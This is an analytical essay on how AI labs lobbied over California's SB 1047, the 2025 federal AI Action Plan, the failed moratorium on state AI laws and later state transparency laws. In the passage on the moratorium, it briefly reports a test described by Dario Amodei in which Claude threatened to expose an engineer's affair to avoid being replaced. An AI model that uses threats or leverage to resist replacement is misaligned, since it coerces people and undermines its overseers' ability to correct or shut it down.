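Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the industry's first safety framework, and had still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models was likely to prescribe the wrong things. It therefore wanted the law to make developers publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, but let them decide what went into it. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic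 reasoned that developers, unlike laptop makers, can train their products to refuse to help a terrorist.

This approach relies on companies fearing a lawsuit after a disaster. Anthropic thought it would appeal to people who doubted the risks, since they could skip precautions "at their own peril", but a disaster would mostly harm other people. A mass-casualty event could also cause damages greater than a developer's entire worth, and liability beyond that amount adds no deterrence. Penalties imposed before any harm occurs don't have this weakness, but they depend on the state knowing what to require.

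Wiener's amendments came out of Wicks's committee on August 15. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarized them item by item in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The final text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request | Met? | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly | Large penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; injunctions possible earlier |
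| Count a protocol's quality in judging whether a developer took "reasonable care" | Yes | First in a list of four factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the compute threshold | Partly | Division gone; the agency could raise or lower the threshold and also regulate auditors |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Yes | Deleted |
| Delete customer checks by data centers | No | Kept |
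| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | No | Also covers any model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Still in, but able to use the developer's reporting system |
| Relax the demand for exact, reproducible tests | Partly | Details due before release, not before training; outsiders must still be able to replicate the tests |
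| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its formal assessment | Apparently | Exception for "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yes | Removed |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and delete the catch-all category of harm | No | No such exclusion; catch-all kept |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Yes | Published, with the full version open to the attorney general |
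| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly | $10 million, alongside the compute threshold |
| Have developers lock up a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Partly | No mention of deletion as a remedy, or of locking up |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No | 72 hours |

Anthropic got five of its 15 requests in full, counting the apparent match, and six in part. It did not get the other four. Some of the partial matches differ significantly from what Anthropic requested. For example, for a model that cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic's formula would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million fine-tuning it, while the limit in the final bill was $10 million.

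The final bill was weaker on penalties than Anthropic's proposal, which would have let the state act against a developer that published no protocol or lied about it, even if no one was hurt. In the final text, the large penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, so the state's main remedy for a missing protocol would have been a court order to write one.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

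Wiener gave Anthropic some of the credit for the amendments. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quoted him as saying that he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Some of the matches between Anthropic's letter and the amendments are also too specific to be chance. Two drafters working separately might both abolish the Division, but they would be less likely to give its power over the threshold to the same agency, or to choose the same $10 million figure for fine-tuning.

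The "many others" also influenced the amendments, although headlines such as TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* mentioned only Anthropic. According to Calvin, start-ups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule, unnamed stakeholders had objected to the overhead of a new agency, and the fine-tuning limit was for open-source developers. By June, the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers could not vouch for a model's safety before training it. Wiener promised the privacy committee in June, a month before Anthropic's letter, that he would rework the enforcement provisions.

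The legal standard was also already getting softer. An earlier version exempted developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had hazardous capabilities. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* recorded the change to "reasonable assurance", and in August the wording became "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

Without Anthropic's letter, Wiener would probably still have dropped the pricing rule and cut back the penalties. It is harder to guess what would have happened to the Division. The change most likely to have come from Anthropic is the clause that ties a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, because that was the center of Anthropic's proposal and no other company is known to have asked for it.

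Critics thought the amendments had gutted the bill. The state did lose its power to penalize a careless developer before anything went wrong, which is a serious loss in a law about catastrophes. A $10 million penalty is also small next to the $500 million in damage that the bill was partly meant to prevent, so most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages and injunctions.

The final text of SB 1047 still required reasonable care, annual audits and a shutdown capability, and still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce any of these provisions before harm occurred. "Gutted" is therefore too strong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill in his newsletter, thezvi, also understated its requirements when he described its safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Calvin and the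 other sponsors had a fair case that the amendments made the bill workable, since courts already know how to apply "reasonable care", whereas no one in 2024 could say what testing would give "reasonable assurance" about a model that did not exist yet.

### Anthropic's second letter

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got everything it asked for. It got about half. In an August 21 letter to Newsom signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

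Anthropic put honesty first among SB 1047's benefits. Several labs had already published safety frameworks, but others had not, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its framework or test results. Anthropic also thought the liability clause would push companies to make their protocols effective, and that the bill would encourage research into reducing AI risks. It expected the burden on companies like itself to be manageable.

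It still worried that the Government Operations Agency could steer developers through its rules for auditors, and that the attorney general could seek injunctions too freely. It repeated its objections to the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

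Amodei presented the letter as a list of pros and cons to help Governor Newsom decide, and did not ask him to sign the bill. News reports said Anthropic "cautiously supported" the bill, which is about the most supportive reading the text allows. The letter also included several points that Newsom could have used to justify a veto.

Anthropic seems to have become more critical of SB 1047 over time. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the details of a protocol would be up to each company, but when it endorsed the successor law, SB 53, in 2025, it contrasted that law with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

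### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Congress

Also on August 21, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) said it shared the goal of developing frontier models safely but thought the federal government should regulate them, while states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Kwon's best argument was that states would compete with federal agencies for experts on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, leaving both levels of government with too few. These threats are national security problems, and most of the people who understand them work for federal agencies. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the country's position against China, and that engineers would leave California.

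The bill already addressed part of this objection. It required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and it yielded to any federal law that preempted it. No patchwork of state laws existed yet, since SB 1047 would have been the first of its kind in any state.

The bigger difficulty was that Congress had no comparable bill for California to defer to. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. None of the bills, as he described them, would require a developer to write a safety protocol, test a model or report an incident. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was still an outline, and the reporting duty in Biden's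 executive order would last only five more months.

In practice, leaving frontier safety to the federal government meant having almost no binding rules for the time being. OpenAI may sincerely have expected Congress to act, and its preference for national rules was not new, since Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023. On the same day, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Congress. It agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory but feared that it "simply will not occur" in time. Anthropic's forecast has held up better, since there was still no federal framework in June 2026.

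Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the bill but didn't call any particular duty unworkable or ask for an amendment. Wiener could negotiate with Anthropic clause by clause, but only the bill's defeat would have satisfied OpenAI.

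Wiener also said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). On national security, he had endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

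CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, made the federal argument against the bill in April, before OpenAI did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom on August 22 that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI's letter gave the argument the backing of a company that the bill was written to regulate and that had called for strict rules a year earlier.

### Other companies, investors and employees

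Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta had its own reason to object, since it releases its models openly and can't control what people do with them afterward. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. His point about standards resembles Anthropic's complaint about immature science, but Anthropic used that complaint to argue for letting companies write their own standards, not for rejecting the bill as Meta did.

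The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. Like the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, most of the biggest developers opposed the bill, which exempted nearly every start-up. Their opposition weakens his 2023 charge that AI executives wanted a cartel.

Anthropic had hoped its changes would win over other opponents, but there is little sign that they did. On August 19 a group of California Democrats in Congress acknowledged the amendments but told the Assembly's speaker that there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). They had already urged Newsom to veto the bill.

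Some of the labs' workers took the other side. In June, current and former OpenAI employees and others published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public about AI risks, and the Assembly privacy committee quoted it at the top of its analysis. The committee then recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and Wiener expanded them, according to LAist. Anthropic tried and failed to narrow these and other provisions, so lab employees may have influenced this part of the bill more than Anthropic did. After OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill, two of its former researchers criticized the company in a letter (DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024)).

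### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He had a point. The state could adjust the compute threshold but not the $100 million one, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. But the labs had not made this argument. Anthropic had considered the focus on expensive models a strength of the bill, and fixing the problem Newsom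 described would have meant regulating more companies.

Newsom's second reason for vetoing the bill was that it was too broad. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. IBM had made a similar argument to the US Senate in 2023 for regulating uses of AI, and CalChamber had argued that liability should fall on people who misuse a model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had relied on this argument in its letters.

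Newsom rejected OpenAI's main point. He wrote "I disagree" in response to those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. But he shared OpenAI's worry about innovation, as did almost every other opponent of the bill.

Newsom's veto message is closest in wording to the letter from Anthropic, the lab that had leaned toward the bill. Anthropic had told him that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", that regulation should be "very adaptable", and that California could draw on the AI Safety Institute's guidance. Newsom wrote that such strategies were "rapidly evolving", that "adaptability is critical", and that the institute was developing guidance. These phrases are common in writing about AI policy, so the overlap is only slight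 evidence that he or his staff borrowed from the letter. If they did, they used Anthropic's reservations about the bill to justify vetoing it.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. Nancy Pelosi and other congressional Democrats had also spoken against the bill, as had two chambers of commerce and a major investor. He would probably have vetoed it even if OpenAI had never written. The companies' combined opposition may have mattered more than OpenAI's letter alone, because they were defending the status quo and needed to persuade only one official.

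Anthropic therefore had clear influence on SB 1047. Both chambers passed the bill with Anthropic's liability clause, along with the provisions the company had failed to remove, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, although Newsom rejected its main argument. Along with the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would study the risks of frontier models. Wiener drew on their recommendations when he wrote SB 53 the following year.

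## Advice to the White House and the attempts to block state AI laws, 2025

Donald Trump returned to the White House less than four months after Newsom's veto. On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, he gave his staff 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The new administration disliked regulation and wanted data centers built quickly, and by the end of July it had given the labs much of what they had asked for. But it could not remove state AI laws for them without an act of Congress, and Congress declined twice that year to pass one.

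OpenAI published its *Economic Blueprint* on January 13, a week before the inauguration. The *Economic Blueprint* argued that Britain had stifled its early car industry with regulation and that the United States should not do the same with AI. Its principles included a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow "common-sense technical standards", and limits on governments' use of AI to control their citizens. These principles are too general to trace into a law, but in March OpenAI (2025) sent the White House a list of specific requests, which it said were derived from the blueprint or, on copyright, updated it.

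The White House had asked for such lists in a February 6 notice, the *Request for Information* from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. According to the notice, the plan would aim to enhance American dominance in AI and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Companies that asked for less regulation were therefore recommending what the administration had already announced.

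### What the companies asked for

OpenAI made the most detailed case against state laws. It counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and proposed letting companies volunteer to work with the Commerce Department, which would test their models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, the companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which had never taken effect. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

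OpenAI was offering little. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most of the top companies had already agreed to government testing under Biden. In 2023 Altman had wanted the government to license models only after they passed tests. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, the tests would be optional, and companies that took them would be exempt from state law.

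Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Google added that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their products. According to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), Meta also wanted preemption and warned of an "unworkable regulatory environment". The main Microsoft requests listed in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* concern energy, data, security and worker training, and do not include preemption. Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption either.

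Anthropic concentrated on testing. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop tests for national security risks. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved at tasks relevant to biological weapons, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making them. Anthropic wrote that if the evidence showed critical risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. None of the other four is known to have asked for a testing requirement. Google wanted voluntary federal evaluations that other countries would accept in place of their own, and Microsoft wanted NIST properly funded.

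The companies had adjusted their language to suit the audience. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI race. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that the word "safety" appeared once in OpenAI's filing, once in Google's and never in Meta's. OpenAI's filing actually used it at least three times, though one use was in the institute's name and two were in a bullet point about standards bodies and foreign regulators. Anthropic presented nearly all its concerns as matters of national security.

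The companies disagreed openly about export controls. In January the Biden administration had issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips middle-tier countries could buy. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier. Google complained that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted a tighter rule. It thought smugglers could exploit a provision that let middle-tier buyers order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. It also asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell to China. Meta mainly wanted no export controls on open models.

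OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted to keep training their models on copyrighted work without paying for it, under fair use. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had free access to such data and American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called this absurd. Meta asked Trump to settle the matter by executive order. An order could have committed federal agencies to a position, but it could not really have settled the matter, because fair use is part of the copyright statute and courts decide how it applies. Anthropic's filing did not address copyright.

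All five companies wanted more electricity. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would require five gigawatts of power by 2027 and asked for a national target of 50 new gigawatts for AI by that year. OpenAI proposed exemptions from environmental review, tax credits, guaranteed government purchases of computing, and a "National Transmission Highway Act" for power lines, pipelines and fiber. Google and Microsoft also wanted a better grid and faster permits.

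### The other ten thousand comments

The White House received 10,068 comments, and two groups used language models to sort them. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that individuals wrote 93 percent of the comments. Most of these were very short and hostile, and about 95 percent concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organizations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 194 concerned export controls. Most of the recommendations on export controls favored making them stronger or more effective. Frontier developers emphasized infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid civil rights and evidence of risk. Anthropic's filing was an exception on risk, since it included test results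 on biological weapons.

Carvão and colleagues, at Harvard, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify each comment by type of organization and by up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini's labels matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about 99 percent of the time for type of organization and about 85 percent for worldview. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off topic or vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". They also read 45 submissions closely. They called preemption a "defining fault line", with industry mostly in favor and civil society groups preferring to let states experiment.

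That finding comes mainly from the close reading and is more reliable than the labels. Two models can agree on a label and both be wrong, and the civil society category included trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and thousands of individuals. Gemini was also instructed to label any comment that emphasized American leadership in international competition a "national security hawk", although the White House had asked everyone how to keep the country dominant. The quotations need some checking too, because Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that one stolen model could "collapse the export control regime", whereas Anthropic wrote "significantly harm" in the filing it published.

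Both studies came out before the Action Plan, so neither measured whose advice the administration took.

### The Action Plan

The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. It contained more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan and with what the administration had done by the end of July.

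| Request | Asked by | Could the administration grant it alone? | Result by the end of July 2025 | Already favored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No | Not granted; agencies told to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Yes |
| Keep a federal office for voluntary testing | Anthropic; OpenAI and Google in similar form | Yes | Granted, under a new name | Doubtful |
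| Require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | Mostly no | Dropped | No |
| Put more countries in the diffusion rule's top tier | OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes | Rule withdrawn in May | Partly |
| Tighten the rule for the middle tier | Anthropic | Yes | Rule withdrawn in May | No |
| Restrict H20 sales to China | Anthropic | Yes | Granted in April, reversed in July | Divided |
| Leave open models free of export controls | Meta | Yes | Granted; plan encouraged open models | Yes |
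| Treat training as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No | Absent from the plan; Trump sympathetic in a speech | Probably |
| Speed up permits for data centers and power | All five | Partly | Granted as far as agencies could | Yes |
| Set a target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Anthropic | Yes | No such target | Unclear |

The labs agreed on permitting more than on any other request, but the administration would almost certainly have done much the same without their filings. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that the plan went further on permitting than the commenters had suggested.

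The administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May, according to Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group. The withdrawal suited Google best, but Nvidia, which makes the chips, had far more to lose from the rule and had attacked it as soon as Biden issued it. The administration also required licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip in April, then told the company in July that it would grant them. These decisions, too, look more like a contest between Nvidia and officials worried about China than a response to Anthropic.

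The decision to keep the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing office, is the one most likely to have been influenced by the labs' advice. In March the institute looked likely to disappear. Meyer reported that mass firings had hit it hard, and Platformer described it as "being gutted". Anthropic asked the White House to preserve it, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, and Google wanted NIST to lead voluntary evaluations. In June the Commerce Department kept the office, renamed it CAISI, and described it as industry's main point of contact for testing. The Action Plan then directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

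The new role is close to what OpenAI had described, and the administration had seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. Still, no official is known to have credited a lab, and people in the national security agencies had their own reasons to want the tests. If the labs did help save the office, they did so together, and the result can't be attributed to any single filing.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* observed that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March filing. This was true of infrastructure, government use of AI, testing and security. The selection problem applies here, because Anthropic had chosen several requests that this White House would like. The same statement said that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the plan "incredibly important" on television,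 according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. OpenAI welcomed the plan in an October filing that asked for more electricity.

The plan was fairly cautious about state laws. It recommended withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, but also that Washington not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted on a much blunter proposal.

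### The ten-year moratorium

In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to the party's main budget bill. The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. At least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no.

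The sponsors put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have no real effect on spending or revenue, and the ban was not obviously about the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. The bill offered an extra $500 million, and states that took it would have to suspend their AI rules. Opponents feared that the condition could also apply to the rest of the $42 billion program.

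The moratorium matched the labs' March requests only loosely. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, alongside a federal framework. The House clause also covered state rules on hiring software, insurance algorithms and chatbots for children, without creating federal rules to replace them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already proposed a "learning period" moratorium in 2024. The labs had helped make the "patchwork" of state laws a standard complaint in Washington, but Republican legislators and their allies probably had more influence on the text.

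The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, also wanted it. But Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that banning state regulation would hold the field back.

Opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the clause in May, and about 260 state legislators followed in June. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove it. Child safety groups objected, as did musicians, who valued a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices.

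Among the leading labs, only Anthropic campaigned against the moratorium. In a New York Times essay on June 5, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". He described a test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after being told it would soon be replaced, and he mentioned worrying results from OpenAI's and Google's models too. He thought AI was improving too fast for anyone to know what rules the country would need in ten years. He argued that blocking state laws without passing a federal one would be the "worst of both worlds".

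Amodei shared some of the other side's concern about conflicting state laws. He proposed a federal standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test for and address severe risks, and suggested that it could eventually supersede state laws. He objected to preempting those laws without a replacement. Anthropic expanded the proposal into a transparency framework in July.

A skeptic could object that Amodei was recommending a rule his company already followed. He acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had such policies, so the law would have required little change from them. He argued that voluntary policies can lapse when competition gets fiercer, and even an undemanding rule can be useful if it prevents that. A bigger weakness was the proposal's dependence on Congress. Only ten months earlier, Anthropic had told Newsom that federal regulation probably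 would not come in time. If that was still right, the states would be making the rules for a while, and Amodei's essay in practice defended letting them do so.

On June 29, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that a company could argue that almost any law placed such a burden on AI. Blackburn withdrew the next day, saying that the text would still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole clause. Early on July 1, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

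The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption, since many of the 99 still wanted some form of it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the clause, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters had no reason to cast a losing vote for an unpopular measure, and even Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Anthropic probably had little effect on the outcome. Amodei gave senators a way to oppose the moratorium without seeming hostile to AI, but Blackburn's stated reasons were about children and musicians, and the governors had more influence with Republican senators than a San Francisco company did.

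### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to put it into the annual defense bill. Trump publicly called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones and suggested including it in the defense bill. By then, AI investors had begun funding campaign groups that favored preemption.

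Adding the preemption clause to the defense bill would have bypassed a reluctant committee, but the bill still needed 60 votes in the Senate, which required support from Democrats. They objected to the clause, as did Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Attorneys general and state legislators wrote to Congress again. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the clause, and the final text omitted it.

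Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with such laws could lose leftover money from the broadband program. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants, and the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to explore whether their powers could preempt state rules.

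These tools have legal weaknesses. In 2023 the Supreme Court made the interstate commerce argument harder to win by upholding a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the cost fell on producers in other states. There was also hardly any federal AI law for state rules to conflict with. Grant conditions are limited because Congress decides what the money is for. Even so, the order might discourage some states from legislating.

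The order also directed two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to write a legislative recommendation for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. It barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

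### The recommendation to Congress

The White House published its four-page framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. States could still enforce laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own use of AI. The exemption for consumer protection went beyond the December list and could be large, since states often write technology rules as consumer protection law.

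The administration seems to have written the framework with the defeat of the moratorium in mind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) reported that Sacks summarized the administration's priorities as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. These match Blackburn's kids, creators and conservatives more closely than they match anything in the labs' filings, since three of the five correspond to hers if "censorship" refers to conservatives' complaints about technology companies.

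The labs did not get a law on copyright. According to the Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, the framework repeated the White House's view that training on copyrighted material is fair use, but acknowledged other views and left the question to the courts.

Like the senators' licensing framework in 2023, the document contained no bill text. Davis Wright Tremaine counted more than two dozen recommendations and noted that the document lacked detail on how to turn them into legislation. Congress still had to decide what counted as an undue burden, which is the main question in drafting a preemption clause. By June 2026 Congress had enacted no federal framework, and the state laws were still in force.

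### Why votes were harder to get than agency action

The Action Plan needed a few officials who worked for the same president to agree, while a preemption law had to pass both chambers, normally with 60 votes in the Senate, and any one of several groups could stop it. The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually lost when the administration pushed for change. Opponents of preemption, who were defending existing policy, won twice in 2025, even though senior officials favored the moratorium and Trump called for the second attempt.

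Preempting state AI laws also takes power from governors, attorneys general and legislators in every state, who are well placed to resist. They belong to both parties and know their members of Congress, and although the companies could outspend them, senators need their goodwill at home. Faster permits, by contrast, burden people living near data centers, most of whom don't know yet that they will be affected.

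Among the requests it could grant by itself, the administration mostly granted those it already liked. Commerce could have tightened the chip rules as Anthropic asked, and the White House could have set a 50-gigawatt target, but neither did. The testing office is the only likely case of the labs changing the administration's mind.

Agencies can reverse their own decisions. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, and no statute guaranteed CAISI's existence. A company planning years ahead would prefer a law, and preemption required one. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, such a law needed at least seven votes from the other side. Democrats were unlikely to provide them for a bill that only removed state protections, so anyone who wanted preemption would have to offer a federal rule in exchange.

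## State transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–2026

While Congress argued about blocking state AI laws, three large states passed new ones. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Labs had been writing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so the framework requirement is the clearest case of a lab idea becoming law. The labs' share of the credit or blame is harder to judge, because academics, advocacy groups and legislators all reworked the idea before it became law.

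### From company policy to state bill

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it adds as its models improve. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft adopted similar documents. In May 2024, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish their frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. CSIS thinks the wording probably resulted from several weeks of negotiation between governments and companies.

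Nobody could enforce these promises, and outside graders have not been impressed by how companies kept them. According to CSIS, one tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse. When the nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' risk management, the highest score was 34 percent.

In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic suggested requiring publication and honesty. When it returned to the subject in 2025, it left out the liability rule that was central to that letter.

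The expert group that Newsom had announced with his veto published its final report on June 17, 2025. The report favored incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and transparency about risks, but it did not endorse any bill. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about lung cancer, as an example of what happens when companies keep their research to themselves.

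SB 53 already existed by then as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Scott Wiener, the author of both bills, turned it into a transparency bill in the second week of July.

Anthropic published its proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), on July 7. Wiener's amendments are dated July 8, and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced them on July 9. One day isn't long enough to draft a statute from Anthropic's proposal. Wiener's staff and Anthropic may have talked beforehand, though neither is known to have said so.

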